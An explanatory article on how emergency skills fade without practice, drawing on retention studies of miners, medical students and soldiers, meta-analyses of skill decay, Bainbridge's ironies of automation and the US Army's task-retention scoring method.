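# Skill decay in infrequently practised emergency procedures

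## What is skill decay, and why are emergency procedures exposed to it?

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill after a period without practice or use. Emergency procedures are especially exposed to it because people may go years after training before they need them.

In *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills in undergraduate medical students*, de Ruijter, Biersteker and colleagues (2014) randomly selected 120 first-year Dutch medical students who had passed a compulsory course in first aid and basic life support (the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep a person alive after the heart stops). One year after the course, 94 of them took a retest. Only 2% passed both the first aid and life support parts, and 68% failed both.

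The year between the course and the retest is the retention interval, the time from when someone last practises or uses a skill to when they are tested on it or need it. In practice, the interval can be much longer. *EC135 pilot died at sea as colleague escaped* (Thorn, 2022) reports that a helicopter pilot who died in a 2018 crash off Western Australia had done no underwater escape training for seven years, though this does not show that more recent training would have saved him.

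The acquisition level is how well a person can perform at the end of training. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a survey of research on skill retention, quotes three reviews from the 1970s that each call this level the best predictor of performance after a gap in practice. One of them adds that how much skill a person loses depends mainly on the length of the gap, and much less on their starting level. If so, well-trained people stay competent for longer mostly because they start at a higher level. Earlier reviews agreed that longer gaps lead to larger losses, and *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) has since examined the relation more closely, using 1,344 measured effects from 457 reports.

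People seldom lose a skill completely. Relearning a faded skill through new practice usually takes less time than learning it did. One review that Gawron quotes found that people typically regained their old standard in fewer than half the attempts they had first needed. This makes refresher training quicker, but it is less help to someone in a burning building, where the outcome depends on the first attempt.

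A person may also be able to write down the right treatment for a collapsed child and still carry it out badly or too late. *Knowledge and skills retention following Emergency Triage, Assessment and Treatment plus Admission* followed 84 final-year medical students in Rwanda after a course in emergency care. Three to nine months later, their median score on a multiple-choice test had fallen only slightly, from 71% to 67%, but the share who passed the practical test had fallen from 98% to 74%, a decline that a written exam alone would not have shown.

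Studies differ on whether skills or knowledge decline faster. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care*, a review of courses for emergencies in pregnancy and childbirth, cites earlier work on resuscitation in which skills declined faster than knowledge. It also cites a study of 111 participants who, after six months, had kept their practical skills but lost the knowledge they had gained. A good score on a test of knowledge is therefore weak evidence of practical skill, and vice versa.

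### Three failures that look the same

When a worker does the wrong thing in an emergency, or does nothing, the skill may have faded. The worker may also never have learned it, or may still have it but not realise that the situation calls for it. These failures look the same to an observer, who can easily guess the wrong cause.

In 1981 US coal mines began supplying self-contained self-rescuers, portable breathing sets for escaping through smoke or bad air. Four years later researchers interviewed more than 50 mine safety experts and heard several accounts of miners who had not put on their sets when they clearly needed them. *An Overview of Research on Self-Contained Self-Rescuer Training* (Vaught, Brnich and colleagues, 1993) reports that the experts generally assumed these miners knew how to use the sets and had panicked or shown poor judgment.

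The researchers then watched workers try, one at a time, to put on a breathing set in a room at a company training centre. The set was on the floor, and each worker began at a signal. Twenty of the workers had practised with the set in 1981 and had seen a demonstration seven months before the trial. Another 16 had a similar history and had also seen a demonstration just beforehand. None of these 36 people put the set on well enough to escape. A third did not even complete the steps that seal the lungs off from the surrounding air: starting the oxygen, inserting the mouthpiece and putting on the nose clips.

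At least some of these workers had never learned the task. Forgetting cannot fully explain the results, because 16 of them had only just seen how to do it. Panic is a poor explanation because there was no smoke in the room, and the workers did not have to recognise an emergency because the researchers told them when to start.

*Expectations Vs. Experience* reports interviews with 48 miners who had escaped from underground fires. None had worn a breathing set before, in training or in an emergency. They did not know that the sets are hard to breathe through, or that breathing gets harder the longer they are worn, and many took out the mouthpiece and breathed the mine air.

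Sometimes people have learned all but one step of a procedure. Many trainers let miners skip inserting the mouthpiece, because cleaning mouthpieces took effort and money and the regulations allowed miners to simulate the step. Vaught, Wiehagen and Brnich (1991), in *Self-Contained Self-Rescuer Donning Proficiency at Eight Eastern Underground Coal Mines*, compared these miners with people who had inserted the mouthpiece in training. Mouthpiece errors accounted for 29 of the 50 failures among those who had skipped the step and 9 of the 36 among those who had practised it. Much of what looked like forgetting at those mines was probably the result of incomplete training.

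Testing people on the day they finish training helps distinguish skill decay from a failure to learn the skill in the first place. *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR* (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) tested 118 people this way, and 86 failed. If the first test had come a year later, all 86 would have looked like cases of skill decay. Of the 32 who passed, 31 came back after a month, and 28 of those passed again.

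Testing people at the end of training and again some months later can show whether they lost a skill or never learned it. But if the examiner announces the emergency, neither test shows whether they would have recognised it. Gawron notes that the first step in responding to an emergency is detecting that something has gone wrong, and most skill tests leave that step out. A nurse might perform perfect chest compressions on a training dummy and still mistake a cardiac arrest for a faint. A lost skill, a skill never learned and a failure to recognise the emergency are all possible explanations for the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose crew did not carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings.

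After a real accident, the records may be too sparse to show whether skill decay played a part. One helicopter accident report, put online by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), concerns a pilot whose employer was required to train him for accidental flight into cloud, where pilots can no longer see the horizon. The company tested only newly hired pilots on this. The pilot had last trained for it 14 months before the crash, but his records did not show what the training consisted of, and investigators could not determine whether he had met the requirement. This evidence does not show whether his skill had faded or had never been adequate, or whether it had anything to do with the crash.

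### Why emergency procedures are exposed

Rarity is the main reason, and it is more extreme for individuals than for the places where they work. Take an invented example. A certain kind of fire breaks out at a chemical plant once in 10 years on average, and five crews share the shifts equally. Each crew is on duty for a fifth of the time, so it can expect to meet a fifth of the fires:

1/10 per year × 1/5 = 1/50 per year

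Each crew can therefore expect such a fire about once in 50 years, and someone who spends a 30-year career on one crew can expect 30/50, or 0.6, fires. If the fires come at random, the chance of never meeting one is e^(−0.6), about 55%. The plant as a whole has had about three fires over the same 30 years, so its managers may well feel that the site has experience with them, even though most of the people on duty at any given time have never dealt with one.

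Having many kinds of emergency does not help much either. If the plant had 20 kinds, each as rare as the fire, a crew would face one every two and a half years. It would gain some useful experience of alarms and working in a hurry, but would still go about 50 years between emergencies of the same kind. In practice, then, the retention interval depends on the training schedule. If the crew trains once a year, an emergency at a random moment comes six months after the last practice on average, and almost twelve at worst.

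People also get no feedback on a procedure they are not using, so they don't find out that they have forgotten it. With a daily task, they usually learn of their mistakes from the result or from a colleague. Vaught and colleagues noted in their 1991 study that miners did not usually get any refresher or evaluation between annual training sessions. One of the miners they tested put the breathing set on backwards and forgot the nose clips, mistakes that a year of ordinary work would not have revealed.

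Time pressure also exposes emergency procedures to skill decay. In routine work, a person who has forgotten a step can look it up in a job aid, which is a checklist, label, prompt or manual for use during the task. Some emergencies do not allow this. A memory item is a step of an emergency procedure that a person must do at once from memory, before opening any checklist. Starting the oxygen is in effect a memory item for a miner in thick smoke, who can neither read instructions nor safely breathe while looking for them. The steps that depend most on memory therefore tend to be those where there is least time to correct a mistake.

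Training often stops once a trainee has performed the procedure correctly. The US Bureau of Mines, the federal agency behind much of the research on breathing sets, tested this approach on 155 of its own professional and technical staff, who each repeated the procedure until they had done it perfectly once. Vaught and colleagues report that when 72 of them were retested ninety days later, 13 could still do it perfectly, another 12 did it well enough to escape, and 47 did not. One perfect run shows that a person can do the task while the demonstration is fresh in mind. Overlearning, which means continuing to practise after the first correct performance, takes more time, and the miners' annual refresher had to cover a dozen or so subjects in eight hours.

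### Bainbridge's ironies

Putting on a breathing set was never part of a miner's daily work, but automation also turns skills that people once used every day into rarely used ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an influential paper about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

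An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill to steady the process. That skill deteriorates without use, particularly the feel for how far to move a control and when. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot the target and make the process oscillate around it. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control it like a beginner again. When the process then swings unexpectedly, such an operator has trouble telling whether the cause is a plant fault or their own misjudged action. There usually is a fault, because that is why the operator had to take over. The plant may be in a degraded mode, in which an automated system still works but has lost some functions or protections. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual after losing some of it through disuse.

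Diagnostic skill also declines without practice. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they gain a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned under manual control, and that their successors would lack that experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Under manual control, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has to act before working out what is happening.

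Having the operator keep watch and call someone more experienced does not solve the problem, because the more experienced person will also be out of practice. Bainbridge says people cannot keep watch reliably either, because even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is not working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so an operator who has lost skill may also fail to recognise the fault in time.

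She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for those. She described it as perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

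Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. As she describes them, the studies of manual control she cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones and do not follow the same operators through years of monitoring automated systems. Her claim that unused skills decline therefore rests on what psychologists knew about skills in general. She also mentions that pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft reported more planning when the autopilot was flying, perhaps because it left them free to think. Automation can evidently help in an emergency as long as it keeps working, so her argument is strongest when the automation itself has failed.

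About 30 years after Bainbridge's paper, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited it with case studies from three fields. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. By her reasoning, this is to be expected, because as technology becomes more reliable, the person standing by goes longer without having to do the job.

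## How fast does an unused skill fade?

Researchers have studied skill decay since the early 1900s, when a few experimented on themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes how one, Swift, learned to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. Another, Hill, tested how quickly typing came back after 25 years and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. In these early studies, people usually did worse when they returned than when they had stopped, but they relearned quickly.

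Modern retention studies follow the same plan with more people. Researchers train a group, test it, wait, and test it again. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (2024), for example, Arthur, Naber and colleagues trained 81 students for five hours over two days on a computer simulation of an oil rig explosion. The students scored points for healing and rescuing survivors and for shutting off oil valves. They were due back after six weeks but returned after 73 days on average. The researchers measured decay as the drop in scores from the end of training to the students' return.

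Studies may measure skill in points, seconds or errors. To compare their results, researchers convert each change in performance into an effect size, d, expressed in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.

d = (average at retest − average at end of training) / standard deviation

When higher scores are better, a negative d means a loss. If a class averages 80 points at the end of training and 72 at the retest, with a standard deviation of 10, d is −0.8. In a class whose scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 5, the same drop gives a d of −1.6. Two studies can therefore report quite different effect sizes for the same drop in points.

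A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes from many studies and gives more weight to the larger or more precise ones. The simplest way to study decay with a meta-analysis is to group the results by the length of the gap in practice and average each group. A newer method, meta-regression, fits a line through all the results. The line's intercept is the predicted change when the gap is zero, and its slope is the further change for each extra month.

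### Three meta-analyses

Winfred Arthur, who led the oil rig study, also led the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, published in 1998, which combined 189 data points from 53 articles. According to Tatel, people tested less than a day after training had lost practically nothing (d = −0.01), while those tested after a year or more had lost about 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.40). A table of the 1998 results in the dissertation covers 178 data points and gives −1.27 for gaps of over a year. By either figure, the average trainee would then score lower than roughly 90% of the class did at the end of training.

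That is a large loss, but there is little evidence for it. Only three data points in the table, covering 275 people, come from gaps of more than a year. About half of all the data points come from gaps of a week or less.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covered only research relevant to training in organisations. Its 111 effects, from 35 manuscripts, averaged −0.38, compared with −0.95 in the 1998 table. People lost very little in the first day (−0.08). For longer gaps, the averages ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, but Wang found no clear linear relationship between time and loss.

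However, when Wang ran a regression, which weighs several factors together, longer gaps went with greater decay. Differences between the tasks may have hidden the effect of time when Wang compared the gaps alone. Wang had no data from gaps of more than 180 days, so this meta-analysis cannot show what happens to someone who trains once a year.

The largest of the three is *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the 2025 review that grew out of Tatel's dissertation. For the dissertation, Tatel and a team of assistants screened more than 20,000 sources. They kept only studies of skills that involve physical movement, which excluded tasks such as describing a procedure or answering questions about it. The published review covers 1,344 effects and separates measures of accuracy (such as the number of errors), measures of speed (such as the time taken), and mixed scores that combine the two. More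 than 80% of the mixed-score results in the dissertation came from medical and dental tasks.

| Measure | Loss at zero months (SD) | Further loss per month (SD) | Average gain from training (SD) | Half the gain lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.49 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.89 | 13 months |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.06 | 2.47 | 11 months |

The monthly losses and the times in the last column are from the 2025 review, and the other figures are from Tatel. The times can be calculated from the other columns. For accuracy, half of the gain is about 0.75. The line starts at a loss of 0.25, so losing the remaining 0.5 at 0.08 a month takes a little over six months. People keep half of their gain in speed for about twice as long, partly because that gain was larger.

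The 2025 review also identified four factors that may slow decay. Skills faded more slowly when the task was real rather than a laboratory exercise, when it was more complex, when people had occasional chances to perform it during the gap, and when the instructions matched how researchers scored it. The evidence for all four is uneven. In the dissertation, most of the statistically significant results were for accuracy or mixed scores, and there were often too few speed results to draw a conclusion.

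### What a 12-month gap might do

Suppose a class finishes an emergency course with an average accuracy score of 80 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and nobody practises for a year. The line for accuracy predicts:

d = −0.25 − (0.08 × 12) = −1.21

Tatel gets −1.18 using a slope with more decimal places. The class average would therefore fall by about 12 points, to 68. If the pass mark is 70 and the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as before, about 84% of the class would pass at the end of the course and about 43% a year later. The class would keep about a fifth of what it gained from training. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.90 for speed and 1.33 for mixed scores, leaving roughly half of the gain in each case.

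These figures probably overstate the loss for a real emergency course, because a third of the accuracy results came from artificial laboratory tasks, such as tapping fingers or tracking a moving target. When Tatel separated the two kinds of task, accuracy fell by 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks and by only about 0.05 on real tasks. After 12 months, the loss was about 2 standard deviations on laboratory tasks and about 0.9 on real ones. With a loss of 0.9, the class in the example would average 71.

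Individual studies also vary widely around the line. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy, 15% in mixed scores and 5% in speed. For accuracy, the standard deviation of the studies' true effects around the line was 0.65, so anything from almost no loss to a loss of nearly 2.5 would not be unusual in a 12-month study. An employer who wants to know how much its own staff forget would learn more by retesting some of them.

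The line also does not show how any one person forgets, because its points come from different people doing different tasks. If researchers tend to test finger tapping after two days and resuscitation after a year, a line between the two results partly reflects the difference between the tasks.

Even within a single study, an average can hide what happens to individuals. If ten miners can all put on a breathing set, and each month one more of them completely forgets the nose clips, the group's average falls in a straight line for ten months, although nobody has declined gradually. Such sudden loss is plausible in emergency procedures because they often consist of separate steps that a person either does or leaves out. If skills are lost this way, it is risky to assume that someone who did well at the last test has become only slightly worse since.

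### Why the reviews disagree

The three meta-analyses drew on different research. Only eight articles appear in both the 1998 meta-analysis and Wang's. The 1998 one included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel excluded because they involve no physical skill. To test how much this mattered, Tatel applied the 1998 methods to only the studies of physical skills published up to 1998. The table compares the results, with the number of data points in brackets.

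| Gap | 1998 meta-analysis, all measures | Tatel's rerun, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The disagreement about the first week rests on the most data, about 90 data points on each side. In the 1998 data, people had lost one standard deviation by the end of that week, while in the rerun they had lost almost nothing. Tatel thinks the choice of tasks is a likely reason, since people may forget a list of meaningless syllables much faster than a skill such as resuscitation. The rerun is more relevant to a company planning its training, and it suggests that people keep physical skills fairly well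 for a week or so.

In both columns, the loss after more than six months is at least one standard deviation, though these estimates come from few studies. The estimate of −2.51 for gaps of over a year is based on seven older results covering 219 people, so it should not replace the smaller losses estimated in the 2025 review.

Neither column falls steadily. In the 1998 data, performance is better two months after training than after ten days, probably because the studies in each row used different tasks rather than because people improved. Within the first row of the 1998 data alone, individual results ranged from a loss of 5.24 standard deviations to a gain of 0.82.

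Differences in the included studies may also help explain Wang's lower average. The 1998 data came mostly from artificial tasks, while Wang included laboratory studies only if they were designed to apply to organisations. Wang also included no studies with long gaps. When reports were incomplete, the 1998 meta-analysis estimated effect sizes from published significance levels (p-values), and Wang did not.

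### A straight line or a curve?

The classic forgetting curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Hermann Ebbinghaus found this pattern in the 1880s by memorising nonsense syllables and testing himself at intervals. Physical skills may not follow this curve, and Tatel concluded that they decline in a straight line.

Tatel tried curves, but for speed and mixed scores they fitted no better than a straight line. A curve fitted the accuracy scores better, but Tatel rejected it as unrealistic because part of it rose, implying that people would improve by staying away from the task for longer. The straight line is therefore the best simple description of Tatel's data, but this is weaker evidence of a steady decline than if studies had tracked skills closely over time and found one.

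The line is doubtful at both ends. At zero months, before anyone has had time to forget, it already shows a loss of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.58 for mixed scores. Every study in the dissertation had a gap of at least 24 hours, so this part of the line is an extrapolation. One explanation is that people lose some skill quickly in the first days and more slowly afterwards. Another is that trainees are warmed up for their last practice run but start the retest cold, in which case part of the loss is not forgetting.

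At the other end, the line predicts an accuracy loss of 2.12 after two years. The average gain from training was only 1.49, so the trainees would be worse than before they took the course. Forgetting alone should not cause that, though a bad habit might. The decline presumably slows as people approach the level they started from. The early typing experiments also suggest that part of a skill can survive for a long time but show up only during relearning.

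The best time to retrain depends on the shape of the decay curve. If skill fades in a straight line, a person tested after six months has lost 0.48 less in accuracy than one tested after 12. If most of the loss happens in the first few weeks, that difference would be smaller, and a very early refresher might be worth more. The studies pooled so far are not enough to determine which shape is right. A better test would give many people the same training and then retest separate groups after, say, a week, a month, six months and two years.

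### What goes wrong in the measurement

A retest is also practice, which is one reason to retest separate groups. Tatel describes a golfer who misses the first putt of a retest by more than two feet, then leaves the rest within six inches of the hole. The average looks good because the golfer was relearning during the test. For emergency skills, the measure should be the first attempt. Tatel used the first trial wherever possible, but many studies reported only an overall score.

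In the oil rig study, Arthur and colleagues had some teams start their return session with the task they had learned as a team, while in other teams each member first ran the simulation alone. The teams that began together showed 0.71 standard deviations more decay, a difference that was not due to the length of the gap. A little individual practice just before the team test, in missions of at most ten minutes, was enough to remove much of the loss.

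This also casts some doubt on the finding that complex skills last longer. Arthur and colleagues point out that a complex task usually needs a longer test, which gives people more time to relearn the task while being tested. Complex skills may be more durable, or they may only appear so because the tests are longer.

*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports an experiment in which 150 participants learned two air traffic control tasks, one more realistic than the other, and two versions of a search task, then returned after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing the results biased the conclusions about decay, especially when people were relearning. According to the paper, researchers have asked many times how much skill survives disuse but still have no definitive answer.

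Some published results suggest that relearning often makes skill loss look smaller than it is. In 378 of the 1,352 effects in Tatel's dissertation, people performed better after a gap in practice than before it. Most of these effects came from gaps of a week or less, where the retest may have worked as another training session. But 122 came from longer gaps, and people do not normally get better at a skill after weeks without practice. If relearning can turn a loss into an apparent gain, it has probably also hidden part of the loss in many of the other results.

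A second problem is that people can trade speed for accuracy. A nurse who has become unsure of a procedure may do it slowly and make no mistakes, so a researcher who counts only mistakes will find no decay. Another nurse may rush and make several mistakes, but will seem to have improved if the researcher measures only speed. In 16 of the 122 odd cases, one measure improved while the other declined. Among studies that reported both, loss of speed and loss of accuracy were barely related (a correlation of 0.16).

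The trade-off between speed and accuracy may also explain why instructions seemed to affect decay. Accuracy scores fell by 0.08 more a month when researchers had asked people to be fast, or both fast and accurate, than when they had asked only for accuracy. The instructions seem unlikely to have made the skill itself fade faster, and Tatel suspects that people balanced speed and accuracy differently at the retest. Both matter in most emergency procedures, but a score that combines them can stay the same while mistakes increase.

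Third, participants may use the skill during the gap. Medical students may have access to a simulator or meet a real case on a ward, and researchers do not always ask. Some studies also test the same people twice, so the first retest serves as practice for the second. Where Tatel could identify opportunities to practise, accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.06 a month. Unrecorded opportunities would therefore make skills look more durable than they are.

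People also drop out before they are retested. In one very large study in the dissertation, 13,176 people completed the training, 726 took the first retest and 258 took the second. Tatel notes that the statistical weighting keeps these uneven numbers from distorting the pooled result much. But we can't tell from the weighting whether the people who came back resembled those who did not. If keener or more confident trainees were more likely to return, the measured loss would again be too small.

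Publication may also bias the results, though the direction is unclear. Unpublished studies found a larger average loss of accuracy than published ones (0.53 against 0.35). Tatel suggests that studies of training may be easier to publish when the skills last. But the loss grew faster over time in the published studies.

Most of these faults make decay look milder than it is, while the use of laboratory tasks makes it look worse. These errors may not cancel out, because their sizes are unknown and will differ between skills. A loss of around one standard deviation after a year without use is a reasonable starting assumption for a physical skill, but the real figure for a particular procedure could easily be half or double that.

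There is very little evidence on longer gaps. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main data, 44% were shorter than a week, while 29 intervals were longer than six months and 14 of those were longer than a year. Tatel fitted the lines to gaps of up to 24 months and left out two longer ones, of five and ten years, because such extreme values would have distorted the monthly estimate. The helicopter pilot who had gone seven years without underwater escape training was therefore far outside the range in which these lines can predict skill loss.

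## Which parts of a procedure are forgotten first?

Much of the research on which steps people forget comes from armies, which teach soldiers many short procedures and have too little time to keep refreshing them all. Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985), in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*, trained about 140 US artillery soldiers on 22 tasks and retested them at two-month intervals. A soldier passed a task only by doing it without errors. On most tasks, soldiers had trouble with just one or two steps and generally remembered the rest.

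Small losses on individual steps can still ruin a procedure. If a drill has ten steps and a person has a 95% chance of remembering each one independently, the chance of remembering all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

### Continuous skills and separate steps

Psychologists distinguish continuous skills, such as steering a vehicle or tracking a moving target, from procedures made up of separate steps. Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues (2007), in *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course (ICCC)*, cite earlier research showing that, without rehearsal, pilots' memory for procedures such as starting the engine would decay to dangerous levels within weeks, but their ability to manoeuvre the aircraft showed almost no loss over long periods.

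Feedback is one likely reason people forget the steps of a procedure sooner than a continuous skill such as steering. A driver who drifts towards the kerb sees the error at once and corrects it, and makes hundreds of such corrections in an hour. Someone who leaves a step out of a start-up procedure may notice nothing wrong, and each run gives only one chance to practise that step. Scoring probably adds to the difference, because one missed step can mean failing the whole procedure, while slightly clumsy steering still keeps a car on the road.

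The contrast has limits, since Bainbridge expected operators who only watch an automatic system to lose their feel for the controls. Pilots who mostly fly on autopilot are an important test of this prediction.

### Steps that nothing prompts

People remember a step in a procedure better when the equipment or the previous step prompts it. For example, a soldier taking a machine gun apart can often see which part has to come off next. In *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a review for the Australian Army, Stothard and Nicholson (2001) explain that recognising the right action from a cue is easier than recalling it without one.

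In one American study from 1979, soldiers tended to forget steps that the previous step did not cue, such as safety steps that were not intrinsic to the process. In another from the same year, the steps soldiers were least likely to recall included uncued steps at the beginning and end of a task, safety steps, and steps judged difficult. Experienced Australian trainers had noticed a similar pattern, and said of some soldiers that "they can shoot but they can't shoot safely".

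Safety checks are easily forgotten because the task usually works without them. Before firing a shoulder-launched rocket, for example, a soldier has to check that nobody is standing where hot gas will shoot out behind it. The rocket fires without this check, so the soldier may skip it many times and not notice the mistake until someone is standing there.

The artillery soldiers also forgot steps that seemed arbitrary. When they lined up a gun's telescope with its barrel, they had to subtract 2.3 mils (a unit of angle) because of a quirk in the gun's design, and they consistently forgot to do this or subtracted incorrectly. They also forgot to place a marker post about 50 metres from the gun, and to set two split rings in the breech with their gaps on opposite sides. When they reassembled a machine gun, many had trouble with the cover because nothing on the gun showed which side the hinge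 pin went on.

Sometimes soldiers remembered the movements but not their purpose. One task was to check a levelling instrument with a coarse scale and a fine scale. The soldier sets one scale to zero and the other to one mil, levels the instrument, then swaps the settings and sees whether it is still level. Many soldiers instead set both scales to zero, levelled the instrument, and then set both to one. It was no longer level, so they reported it as faulty. Rose and colleagues concluded that these soldiers had learned the steps by rote, without understanding them well enough to notice the mistake.

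Performance declined more on tasks that depended mostly on memory or judgement than on physical ones. In an earlier phase of the same project, the researchers trained 165 infantry soldiers on 18 tasks. Two months later, none of those retested could correctly name the military vehicles they had learned, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. The soldiers still did some of the physical tasks quite well.

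Vehicle mechanics, by contrast, forgot little in two months. They averaged less than one error per task, although they worked more slowly and fewer of them completed some tasks perfectly. The researchers attributed how little the mechanics forgot to their having technical manuals and no time limit. People in an emergency often have no manual and must act quickly.

Prompts may also explain why people sometimes remember complicated tasks well. Stothard and Nicholson cite a study in which tank gunners retained much of their simulator skill for up to 22 months, and suggest that people can remember a complex task if they learn it well and it provides enough prompts. This would fit the 2025 meta-analysis, in which more complex skills faded more slowly. A long procedure with a clear prompt at every step may be safer than a short one with a single unprompted step.

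### The User's Decision Aid

The US Army wanted to know which tasks needed refresher training without testing large numbers of soldiers on every one. The project that trained the mechanics, infantry and artillery soldiers produced a questionnaire for this, called the User's Decision Aid. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) explains how to use it on paper or on an Apple II computer.

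A rater who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it. Each answer carries points, and a higher total means soldiers should forget the task more slowly. The last two columns of the table show scores for an invented emergency drill, first done from memory and then with an excellent job aid. A dash marks a question the rater skips.

| Question | Points for each answer | From memory | With excellent aid |
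|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a job or memory aid? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 | – | 56 |
| 3. How many steps are there? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more than ten 0 | 12 | – |
| 4. Must the steps follow a fixed order? | None 10, all 5, only some 0 | 5 | – |
| 5. Does the task have built-in logic? | All steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | 11 | – |
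| 6. Is there a time limit? | None 40, fairly easy to meet 35, difficult to meet 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. How much thinking does it need? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8. How many facts must a person memorise? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more than eight 0 | 13 | 20 |
| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | No facts 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 | 12 | 34 |
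| 10. How much motor skill does it need? | None 2, small 0, considerable 16, very great 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **56** | **114** |

A task has "built-in logic" if people can tell from the task itself whether they are doing it correctly, for example because a part will not fit after a mistake. Tasks with many "if this, then that" branches score low on built-in logic, as do tasks with safety checks that interrupt the flow. Thinking counts as complex when a person has to choose between options using subtle clues, such as the differences between two types of aircraft.

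The number of steps matters less than a difficult time limit. A single-step task scores only 25 points more than one with over ten steps, while removing a difficult time limit adds 40. Surprisingly, a task that needs considerable motor skill scores higher than one that needs none. This may be because the manual's examples of considerable motor skill, driving a car with a manual gearbox and tracking a moving target, are largely continuous skills.

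Raters must score the task as the Army tests it, even if soldiers would do it differently in combat. The method therefore predicts how many soldiers would pass a test, but not whether any individual would, and it does not account for how much a mistake would matter.

A formula turns the total score into the share of soldiers who can still do the task after a given number of weeks:

share still able = ((score − 80) / 100)^(weeks / 8)

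After eight weeks the exponent is 1, so the predicted percentage is the score minus 80. The manual gives the example of a task that scores 140. After eight weeks, 60% of soldiers should still be able to do it, and after 16 weeks, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Under the formula, 40% of the soldiers who can still do this task lose the ability every eight weeks.

This pattern differs from the straight line that Tatel fitted, but that line describes average scores, while the Army's formula describes the share of people who make no mistakes.

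Users of the paper version look the answer up in a table. Savick (2002), in *Personnel and Training Evaluation for the M270A1 Fire Control System*, reprints the tables from which these percentages come:

| Score | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or less | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | 87% | 59% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 140 | 93% | 77% | 46% | 21% | 4% |
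| 150 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 34% | 11% |
| 175 | 99% | 97% | 92% | 85% | 73% |
| 180 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Scoring an emergency drill

In the invented drill, an operator at a chemical plant has to isolate a gas leak. The procedure has eight steps in a fixed order, and only a few give any sign that the operator has done them correctly. The operator must work out from the pattern of alarms which section is leaking, remember half a dozen valve numbers, and finish within a time limit that many people fail to meet. The valves are fairly easy to turn.

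Performed from memory, the drill scores 56. The table predicts that 2% of operators could still do it perfectly after one week, and nobody after two. With an excellent job aid, such as clear illustrated instructions beside the valves, the score rises to 114. The nearest row in the table, 115, gives 59% after one month, 20% after three months and 4% after six. Even with the aid, almost nobody trained annually would be able to pass at the end of the year.

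The prediction for performing the drill from memory is hard to take literally. In the Bureau of Mines retest, 18% of staff could still put on a breathing set perfectly after ninety days, close to the table's predicted figure for a score of 115.

A score of 56 is also far below the lowest score in the artillery trial, which was about 112 when worked out from the predictions. The formula stops working at a score of 80, where it predicts that nobody can do the task after any interval. A score as low as 56 is safer to treat as a warning not to rely on memory than as a forecast for a particular week.

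The benefit of the job aid is uncertain too. The researchers first worked out the points from data on 54 tasks, of which 49 had no aid and none had an excellent one. They therefore chose the value for an excellent aid themselves, to make up for the questions that the rater skips. In the invented drill, this choice accounts for half of the 58-point gain, and the other half comes from the operator no longer having to remember the valve numbers. Trials of checklists are better evidence of how much an aid helps.

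If engineers could slow the leak enough for most operators to meet the time limit, the drill with the job aid would gain another 35 points under this scoring and reach 149. About 58% of operators should then pass after three months, instead of 20%.

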